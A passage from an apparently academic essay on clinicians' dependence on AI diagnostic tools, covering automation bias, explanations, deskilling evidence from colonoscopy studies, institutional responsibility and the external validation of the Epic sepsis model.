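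Clinicians' ability to tell when an output is wrong depends heavily on what they have to check it with. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) discusses an ethnographic study by Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists in three departments of one teaching hospital. The radiologists often disagreed with the tools, but they worked through the disagreements in only one department. Those reading chest CT scans could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images, while those reading a single X-ray of a hand could do almost none of this. In the departments where outputs were hard to question, radiologists either accepted or dismissed them without scrutiny.

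This is good evidence for the Delft emphasis on workplaces, since the radiologists in all three departments were trained specialists. It also shows that someone who can't check an output won't necessarily follow it, because some of these radiologists ignored the tool. On the Delft view, ignoring it might well be the wrong thing to do.

Clinicians' knowledge also affects whether they can spot errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that language models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians with rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. The less experienced physicians gained markedly less when the models' answers were biased. So the clinicians with the most to gain from a tool may also be the least able to catch its mistakes, which makes it hard to reserve the tool for those who can supervise it.

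### Why errors go unnoticed

A doctor usually asks a colleague for an opinion when she is in doubt and already has some idea of what is wrong with the patient. Hanhart and Zohar observe that an algorithm produces an output for every patient before she asks. Often she hasn't yet formed her own view, so a wrong output doesn't contradict what she thinks.

Checking also takes time. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had about twelve minutes per case, and a doctor on a busy night may have less. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to corroborate. Safety requires roughly the opposite, because mistakes are most likely to get through in the outputs that are hardest to corroborate.

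Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to when they should check an output. Students in the trial by Teng and colleagues rated their confidence on a three-point scale at 1.42 without an explanation, 1.90 with a correct one and 1.92 with a misleading one. Those who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Something similar may happen with radiologists in training. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents looked at mammograms again with AI and changed their grade in 9.7% of readings, but changed their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. The study had no group that looked twice without AI, so the second look may explain part of this.

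Doctors can also misjudge how accurate a tool is. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, doctors who had done an exercise meant to match their trust to a tool's performance still overestimated its accuracy by about 30%, and their diagnoses were no better than a comparison group's.

If a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, a clinician who checks every output will spend most of her effort confirming correct ones, so she may reasonably start checking less. She is then unprepared for the other five. Hanhart and Zohar add that a model's mistakes affect whole groups of patients, often those who were scarce in its training data. A clinician who rarely sees such patients may find the tool nearly faultless. To know that it is unreliable for a particular patient, she would need to know how its developers trained it and where it fails,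 which clinical experience won't teach her.

### Explanations, heat maps and traffic lights

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, a study by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, explanations made an AI's advice more persuasive to medical students, whether or not the advice was good. Many developers hope that clinicians who see the reasons for an output will notice when the reasons are bad. The study tested this with 257 students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with a reward for accuracy. Adding an explanation raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong, though the figures vary somewhat between drafts of the paper.

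On these figures, explanations raise average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. Nearly any tool that a hospital would consider buying is right more often than that. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would conclude that explanations help, and would not notice that they also make the tool's mistakes harder to catch.

For images, the usual explanation of an output is a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map, but the heat map's added improvement was not statistically significant. In a 2023 vignette trial by Jabbour and colleagues, image-based explanations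 did not reliably protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model.

A heat map over a shadow on the lung shows that the shadow affected the output, but it doesn't show whether the shadow is pneumonia, which is what the doctor wants to know. Sánchez adds that different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own reasoning raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI support alone to 82.7%. The explanations may have helped because a dermatologist can check a claim about a visible feature, such as an irregular border, by looking. But only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

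Stating how uncertain an output is might work better than defending it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, though the true benefit could plausibly be between about 1 and 14 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

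The researchers calculated the traffic light from the ratings of three language models from different families, not from ChatGPT's own estimate of its uncertainty, so the physicians were in effect getting a second opinion. If those models all miss the same error, the light will be green for a wrong diagnosis. A physician who follows the light may make fewer mistakes, but she still can't assess the diagnosis herself, and now she depends on the light as well. Durán and Jongsma made this objection to explanations that come from a second program. As reliabilists, they could still accept the traffic light if someone had tested how often it was right. For Pozzi and colleagues, it would help only if it left the physician the time and means to act on a red light.

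### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct outputs. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the earlier GPT-4 trial, found that access to the model barely helped physicians. According to Sánchez, the researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. They didn't test this, and clumsy prompting could also explain the result.

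Medical Economics, a trade magazine, summarises an essay by researchers who see "algorithm aversion" as a problem. This is people's tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgement. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The magazine also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

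Clinicians both follow tools too readily and reject them too readily, as one would expect of people who can't easily tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Urging them to be more sceptical will then make them reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones.

A calculation shows how costly that can be. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question and is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. A doctor is quite good at sensing trouble. She doubts 70% of the wrong outputs, which is 35 of 50, but she also doubts 10% of the correct ones, which is 95. So of her 130 doubts, only 35 are justified, or about 27%. If she overrules the tool whenever she has a doubt, she ends up with 890 correct answers:

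950 − 95 + 35 = 890

She would have got 950 right by always deferring. Her doubts are like the sepsis alerts in the earlier example, informative but usually false. If she has time to follow them up with a scan or a call to a specialist, they are very valuable, because the 130 cases she doubts include 35 of the 50 mistakes. If she has to decide at once, she does better to ignore them.

This means the Delft argument doesn't have to show that clinicians are blind to errors to establish a duty to comply. A doctor may catch 70% of errors and still be unable to justify acting on any one doubt, provided the tool is good enough and she has no time to check. With a worse tool, the duty goes away. If the tool were right only 70% of the time, 75% of the same doctor's doubts would be correct, and she would get 840 answers right out of 1,000, instead of 700, by overruling it whenever she doubted it.

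### How average accuracy can hide the tool's errors

Clinicians' overall accuracy in a study can rise with a tool even if the tool makes them worse at catching its mistakes. In the table below, the tool marks 900 of 1,000 cancers and misses 100. Readers find 71% of the missed cancers without the tool and 39% with it, which are the rates from Taib and colleagues. The other numbers are invented, including the assumption that readers find 80% of the marked cancers without the tool and 92% with it.

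| | Cancers | Found without the tool | Found with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool marks the cancer | 900 | 720 | 828 |
| Tool misses the cancer | 100 | 71 | 39 |
| Total | 1,000 | 791 | 867 |

Overall detection rises from 79% to 87%, so the tool is well worth having. But when the tool misses a cancer, readers now find little more than half as many as before. In general, if the tool is right in a share *a* of cases, the average improves when:

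*a* × gain when the tool is right > (1 − *a*) × loss when the tool is wrong

Here, detection rises by 12 percentage points for cancers the tool marks and falls by 32 for cancers it does not mark, so average detection rises if the tool marks more than about 73% of cancers.

Real studies show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led inexperienced residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. The headline gain of 2.6 percentage points is the difference between the two.

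This might be acceptable if the losses fell on people at random. But if the tool's mistakes fall on particular groups, as Hanhart and Zohar expect, those groups will lose each time while everyone else gains. Reporting accuracy separately for the cases the tool gets wrong would at least show this, and researchers often already have the data to do it.

### How far the experiments apply to real wards

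Researchers can't plant errors in the care of real patients, so nearly all the direct evidence comes from invented tasks. Some differences between these tasks and work on a ward make errors easier to spot, while others make them harder.

Several of these experiments probably make clinicians look worse than they are. No patient is harmed if a participant gets a vignette wrong, so she may try less hard. She can't examine the patient, ask him another question or wait to see whether he improves. If she makes a mistake, no nurse or pharmacist will catch it. The tools are also wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' test cases and half of Qazi and colleagues', far more often than a usable product would be, so the error totals exaggerate how much harm a real tool would do.

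But clinicians may be less likely to catch a particular error at work than in a study. Frequent errors in a study may put participants on their guard, whereas a clinician on a ward might see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one, and may have stopped checking by then. Experiments also usually give participants a quiet room and one case at a time, and some tell them that the study is about AI. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more.

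The best evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez reviews. Researchers randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If readers had relied on the AI so much that they missed many cancers it didn't flag, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so it was clearly not much worse with AI and may have been better. This result is a strong reason not to apply the figures from the mammography experiments directly to screening programmes. It doesn't show that readers caught the AI's mistakes, though, because the trial compares totals, and the totals in the table above also improve.

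There is less evidence on language models. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. Their notes were much the same with or without its help. That is mildly reassuring, but the trial doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* did find signs of over-reliance when an assistant made suggestions while physicians were still talking to simulated patients, a setting closer to ordinary practice than written cases.

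None of these studies took place in an intensive-care unit, where the duty to comply is most plausible. Vignettes may reflect decisions there better than in an outpatient clinic, because the doctor is short of time and the patient may be unable to answer questions. But the doctor also has other measurements on the monitor and a nurse who has watched the patient all night. No one has tested how often the measurements and the nurse's observations are enough to identify a false warning of circulatory failure.

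## Whether routine use weakens clinicians' own skill

Clinicians who catch a tool's mistakes mostly do so with knowledge they acquired without it. An experienced radiologist can disagree with a suggested grade because she has graded thousands of mammograms by herself. If regular use of a tool weakens that ability, she will be less able to check the tool, so she will have more reason to defer to it and will get even less practice. Her dependence would then grow even if the tool never improved.

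Suppose the doctor in the earlier example of 100 patients gets worse and is now right about 70 of them instead of 80, and the tool is right about all ten patients she newly gets wrong. They now disagree about 30 patients instead of 20, and the tool is right about 25 of those 30, or 83% instead of 75%. The case for deferring to the tool is stronger only because she has become worse. In the Delft philosophers' terms, she has lost some of the independent grounds that could have freed her from a duty to comply.

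A tool could damage clinicians' skill in three ways. In deskilling, a clinician loses a skill through lack of unaided practice. In never-skilling, a trainee doesn't acquire the skill because a tool did the work from the start. In mis-skilling, a clinician learns the tool's errors and keeps making them without it. Most of the clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, where researchers can measure performance by the adenoma detection rate.

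### Four Polish centres

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks polyps, as part of a randomised trial. From then on, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers looked back at colonoscopies done without the software and compared those from about three months before its introduction with those from about three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

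Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be small or could be more than a third of the original rate. After adjustment, mainly for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). That would lower the original 28.4% to about 21.5%, so the adjustment didn't make the fall any smaller.

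The rate fell in all four centres. Among the endoscopists, the five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the best performers' rates fell most, but it doesn't easily explain a fall in the overall average.

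Workload might explain the finding. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without the software, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Doctors may have hurried with so many more patients, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. In her commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, considers this an important gap. She also finds it unclear whether the trial had randomised all the later patients to an examination without AI.

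The patients may have differed too. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of patients in the earlier period and 40% in the later one, so the adjustment can't fully account for why they came. Sánchez calls the result only a "signal" and adds underlying trends and season as possible explanations. The earlier period fell mostly in autumn and the later one mostly in winter.

The result on days when the software was on is also hard to explain by deskilling alone. Randomised trials usually find that such software raises detection, yet the doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% without any software a few months before. Deskilling would explain this only if they had lost six percentage points of their own and the software made up for only three. A change in patients or workload seems at least as plausible, since it would have lowered detection both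 with and without the software. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance.

Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that the trials may be misleading. If the doctors in a trial's control group had already grown used to AI, they would do worse without it, and the software would look better than it is. Zhou replies that no one can tell without checking whether the control doctors in each trial had used such software.

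Even if the software did cause the fall, a lapse in attention may explain it better than a loss of skill. The doctors were still doing 47% of their colonoscopies without the software, so they hardly lacked practice, and three months is a short time to lose what they had learned over decades. A doctor who is used to the software's help may look less carefully when she doesn't have it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less with the software on. Doctors can presumably regain attention much faster than a lost skill.

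### What happened after the software was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether any loss lasts. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. They did 5,013 during the study, between November 2021 and June 2025. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp that they judged by eye to be 5 mm or larger.

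| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with the software on. After the software was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The lasting improvement suggested by the 36.3% almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer each in the last phase, so the figure mostly reflects the other four, most of whom had found more polyps from the beginning.

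The change was not statistically significant, but some doctors may still have lost skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after removal was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that implies a rate between about 23% and 31%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a loss of four or five points. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

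The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they paid it little attention. If so, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it, and their results are weak evidence about specialists who rely heavily on a tool. The less experienced doctors benefited from it, but they were still learning. Their colonoscopies in the last phase came, on average, almost two years after they joined the study, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

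The two studies also address different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian trial is stronger evidence on whether doctors lose skill permanently, because it followed the same doctors through planned phases and included more than twice as many unaided colonoscopies. The Polish design is closer to the Delft philosophers' concern, since a clinician who has to check a tool usually works with it every week. But too much else changed at the Polish centres to draw a confident conclusion.

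Both results could be right, because the Norwegian count leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas found, those most likely to become cancer, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). Any decline in detection may therefore have been mostly in small polyps, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to settle this. Neither study measured whether doctors using the software became worse at noticing what it missed.

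A Japanese study is a better check on the Polish result because its doctors also continued to use the software. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists for three years through 4,712 colonoscopies, some done with the software and some without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had previously found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies kept improving in colonoscopies done without it, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to affect these results too.

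A large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists therefore seems unlikely so far, though they may still be less attentive on days without the software. But these doctors all kept doing some colonoscopies unaided or went back to doing so. *Is AI ruining our skills* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants at a firm where they had used an automated system (not AI) continuously for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Hospitals that leave their software on all the time may resemble that firm more than the Polish centres.

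### Trainees who learn with the tool

A trainee has no earlier skill to fall back on. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) worry that trainees will look for the software's marks instead of polyps and never learn to search the bowel as good endoscopists do. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports a similar concern from an editorial, that trainees may come to depend on the software, which would hide their weaknesses until it is removed.

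The only direct comparison here found the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six new endoscopists in Poland, three trained with detection software and three without. It examined each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies, which followed at least 500 supervised ones. Those who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught these doctors to look more carefully.

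This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it effectively compares three doctors with three others. The confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points is based on the 6,000 patients and doesn't account for how much doctors vary. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors' rates ranged from 22% to 46% before they used any software. With differences that large, two groups of three could easily differ by five points by chance.

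*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that these doctors detect more adenomas while the software is on. It identifies their later performance without the software as the priority question for research. The existing trials can't show whether trainees have learned anything, since a trainee who only follows the software's marks will also find more adenomas.

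Lenharo reports on a trial outside medicine that measured learning separately from performance. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant users did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to check the assistant's work. Because the trial used one short task, it shows only that they learned less that day.

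How much trainees learn may depend on the type of help they get. When software marks a spot in the bowel, the trainee can look at it, decide what it is and later see the laboratory result, so she can learn from every mark. An engineer who receives finished code, or a junior doctor who receives a finished list of diagnoses, can skip the work she would have learned from. If this is right, language models carry a greater risk of never-skilling than polyp software does, but the colonoscopy studies can't test that.

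There is even less evidence of mis-skilling. To show it, researchers would have to give clinicians a tool with a known flaw, take it away and see whether the clinicians kept making the tool's mistake. None of these colonoscopy studies did this. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, misleading explanations drew students towards particular wrong answers, but this happened while the students were reading the explanations.

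Mis-skilling might appear in the detection of serrated polyps, which are often flat and hard to see. In a meta-analysis that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) review in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, software improved adenoma detection but made no significant difference for serrated lesions. A trainee who learned to look only for what such software marks might overlook serrated polyps for years. But Orzeszko and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with the software detected more of these lesions afterwards (12.5% against 7.1%), so for now mis-skilling is mostly a hypothesis.

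Many clinicians worry about losing skills, particularly among trainees. In the 2026 AMA survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and 70% were very or somewhat concerned about today's students and residents, according to EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* puts concern at 77% among doctors and 70% among nurses, from a survey of 355 clinicians. Diagnostic Imaging reports another survey in which only 39% were concerned about over-reliance and loss of skill. Differences in wording may explain much of that gap. These surveys measure worry, not skill, and clinicians whose skills are slowly declining may not notice.

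### If the tool is always there

Few people mind that doctors have become worse at long division, because calculators are cheap, reliable and everywhere. Perhaps clinicians can let other skills go for the same reason. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter about the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who can rely on software to check each frame might put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which polyps matter. Stefan Buijsman co-wrote both this letter and the 2025 Delft paper, so the Delft position needn't imply that every lost skill is harmful.

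Some evidence suggests that patients are better off overall. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before that era. If the software caused that difference, the benefit would outweigh a modest loss of unaided skill. But colonoscopy may have improved in other ways between the two periods. The American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against the software. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AGA Guideline Paradox*, the association's experts estimated, with very low certainty, that the software would prevent 11 cancers and 2 deaths per 10,000 people.

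Even according to the letter, reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the software is absent, degraded or misleading. It is quite ordinary for the software to be absent. Zhou's hospital tried detection software for three months, saw no benefit and didn't keep it. Doctors also move to hospitals that have never had it.

When software misses a polyp, the screen looks just as it would if there were no polyp, whereas a broken calculator is usually easy to spot. To notice the mistake, the doctor needs the skill that the software was supposed to make unnecessary. Clinicians can therefore safely give up a skill only if the tool hardly ever fails or if they can recognise its failures in some other way.

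The reply works best where clinicians never had the skill. For example, an intensive-care doctor who could not have predicted circulatory failure herself loses little skill by using a model that predicts it. She could still lose the ability to judge at the bedside whether a warning fits the patient, because she no longer forms an opinion before seeing the model's prediction. That loss would matter most to the Delft argument, and studies of polyp detection can't show whether it happens.

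### How often the software can be off

Suppose that software adds 6.8 percentage points to a doctor's detection rate when it is on, and takes 6 points away when it is off, both compared with her rate before she used it. Whether patients gain on average depends on how often she works without it. If *u* is the share of colonoscopies she does unaided:

average change = (1 − *u*) × gain when on − *u* × loss when off

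This is zero when:

*u* = gain / (gain + loss) = 6.8 / (6.8 + 6) = 0.53

An endoscopist who does more than about 53% of her colonoscopies without the software will find adenomas in fewer patients than she did before she started using it. If she used to find them in 284 of every 1,000 patients and now does 300 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without the software, she will find them in about 314. If she does 600 without it, she will find them in about 275.

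This is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the figures used for the loss and the gain. The table uses the Polish estimate of the loss and both ends of its confidence interval. The gain of 8.0 points is the average from 44 randomised trials, which Zhou cites. The gain of 3.8 comes from a single trial mentioned in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a randomised study that itself found no significant improvement among experienced endoscopists. The gain of 6.8 is an assumed value between these two.

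| Gain when on | Loss of 1.6 points when off | Loss of 6.0 | Loss of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 points | 70% | 39% | 27% |
| 6.8 points | 81% | 53% | 39% |
| 8.0 points | 83% | 57% | 43% |

The results from the Polish centres don't match the illustration. Their doctors did 47% of the later colonoscopies unaided, so with a gain of 6.8 percentage points when using the software and a loss of 6 without it, they should have found adenomas in about 29% of all patients in that period, but they found them in 24%. The Polish data give no break-even point, because the doctors did worse than before even when using the software. Either something else lowered detection at these centres, in which case the software may have reduced unaided detection by less than six points, or the trials overstate what the software adds. Combining the loss from Poland with the gain from the trials, as the illustration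 does, is therefore risky.

The formula also assumes that the loss stays the same however often doctors use the software. Doctors who almost never work without it might lose much more than the Polish doctors, who worked without it nearly half the time. If the Norwegian result is closer to the truth and the lasting loss is about zero, using the software is worthwhile whenever it helps at all, though it didn't seem to help the experienced Norwegians.

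An average gain can also leave some patients worse off. In the example with 300 unaided colonoscopies, the doctor finds adenomas in 30 more patients overall, but her detection rate in the 300 patients she examines without the software is 22.4%, instead of the 28.4% it would have been if the hospital had never bought the software.

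## Who is responsible for keeping independent judgement possible

The endoscopist in that example can do little for her 300 patients. Her hospital bought the software, and she may have no say over which days it runs. Van den Hoven's idea of meta-task responsibility applies to situations like hers, where people can do their work well only if someone has made the right arrangements beforehand.

### A duty to look after the conditions of work

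Van den Hoven builds on the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who holds that having a responsibility means having to see to it that something happens. A doctor on a night ward must see to it that patients with sepsis get treated and that no one comes to harm in the process. Van den Hoven adds a higher-order duty: the doctor must also see to it that conditions allow her to do both. If she knows that the ward has too few doctors at night for anyone to examine a patient after an alert and says nothing, she has failed in this duty, however well she handles each alert.

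On van den Hoven's account of enslavement, a dependent user is not morally responsible for a disaster. But once she has a meta-task responsibility, her dependence is at best a partial excuse. She may be blameless for acting on a false warning but still responsible for working for months with a system she knew nobody had tested.

Rooksby thinks this asks too much of the user. Her example is a man who feeds his dog by taking the bus to the butcher every Saturday. Keeping his Saturdays free and knowing which bus to catch are matters of his own capacities. Whether the butcher has meat is not, and Rooksby would ask him only to take reasonable steps to make sure of it. A clinician depends in the same way on software, colleagues and superiors, and if she had to check on all of them, she would be supervising the whole hospital.

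A nurse couldn't check a machine learning system herself. She might spot a false assumption about patients, but bugs and unexpected interactions between systems often escape specialists too. If she hired an expert to look for them, she couldn't judge the expert's verdict and would be as dependent as before. It is also unclear what a hospital would gain from every employee commissioning a separate check.

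Rooksby also worries about the power consultants have over junior doctors. Hospital records mix software output with what people enter, and users often can't tell which is which. If a junior doctor were responsible for the accuracy of everything she relied on, she would have to check her consultants' entries for errors, and might have to look for deliberate falsehoods. That would be a lot to ask of her, because she depends on them for references.

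Rooksby concludes that the duty falls first on the group, which should then divide it among its members, aiming for good outcomes and fairness. When people take on a joint task and one of them can't do his part, the others must together make sure it gets done, but no particular person has to do it until they decide who will. The hospital, unlike the junior doctor, has control over the software and the consultants.

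Rooksby admits that her view works best for a group of equals who decide together, which a hospital is not. A night nurse never agreed to the sepsis software and can't reassign anyone's duties. This seems a reason to place more of the duty on the managers who buy the software and set the rota, rather than on the nurse. A bigger gap is that developers don't belong to the group. Rooksby also concedes that her view may leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster, which is a good reason for hospitals to assign these duties to named people before anything goes wrong.

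### What developers owe

Developers know which patients a model was trained on, which measurements it uses and how it performed in testing. A hospital can't discover most of this by itself, and a doctor certainly can't. *Artificial intelligence in health care* argues that developers and safety engineers should therefore share the moral accountability for harm to patients. The clinician makes the final choice but doesn't control how the system interprets the data, and that interpretation is a large part of the decision.

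The most useful performance figure developers can disclose is the share of alerts that are correct at the threshold the tool uses. They often report the area under the curve instead. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It is a fair way to compare two models, but a doctor can't learn from it what share of alerts are correct.

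Developers should also disclose known failures. Epic, for example, advises hospitals that the second version of its sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour of care unless a complete blood count result is available. A doctor who doesn't know this might be reassured when a patient who has just arrived has no alert.

To use an output well, a clinician also needs to know something about what it is based on. The original Epic model's inputs included antibiotics. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and the patient's score then rises, she may take the rise as confirmation when it only reflects her own suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation in 77,000 adult inpatients that examined this problem, because some of the information in the model becomes available only after clinicians suspect sepsis.

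A list of inputs would have warned her, and it is much easier to provide than an explanation of how a neural network weighs them. Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that people can use opaque tools accountably without such explanations. That may well be right, but developers should still say what goes into the model.

Even a conscientious developer can't foresee everything that will matter on a ward. *Artificial intelligence in health care* discusses AI Clinician, a prototype from Imperial College London that uses 48 items from the electronic record to recommend doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The record doesn't capture all the fluid that a patient loses, so the system might recommend more fluid even when any doctor could see that the patient already has too much. A doctor might also ignore a bizarre blood result as a probable laboratory mistake,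 while the system treats it as accurate.

A product may have no single developer who knows all of it. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (Drabiak, 2022) describes how several companies may build different components in different places, without anyone overseeing how they fit together. The company that sells the product should have to find out how they do, since the hospital is less able to.

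### Why hospitals have to test tools themselves

The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen when hospitals rely on a developer's figures. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients admitted to the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and reported an area under the curve of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

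The model generated alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of them. Only 183 of these stays, about one in 38, involved a septic patient who had not received antibiotics in time. These were the only stays in which an alert could have warned doctors about sepsis they hadn't already acted on.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes. He considers that definition imprecise and of little use to patients or hospitals. A hospital that read only the headline figure could not have known that the figure depended on this definition.

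The earlier sections gave the model's sensitivity as 33% and its specificity as 83%. Where 5% of patients have sepsis, about the rate in the later Michigan evaluation, 100 patients in 2,000 are septic and the model flags 33 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 1,900, which is 323. So 33 of 356 alerts are correct:

33 / 356 = 0.093, or about 9%

That is below the 10% threshold at which the doctor in the earlier example had to treat. If she has only the alert to go on, she has no duty to follow it and, on those values, should not treat. In the 2021 study, nearly 7% of stays involved sepsis and 12% of alerts were correct, just above the threshold. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the share of correct alerts would fall below the threshold at sepsis rates under about 5.4%.

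No doctor can tell from the bedside whether her ward is at 5% or 7%, so whether she was obliged to act on the alert depended on a figure that only her hospital could give her.

Much has changed since the 2021 study. In 2022 Epic released a new version that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and admissions at four American health systems. It beat the old version everywhere, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

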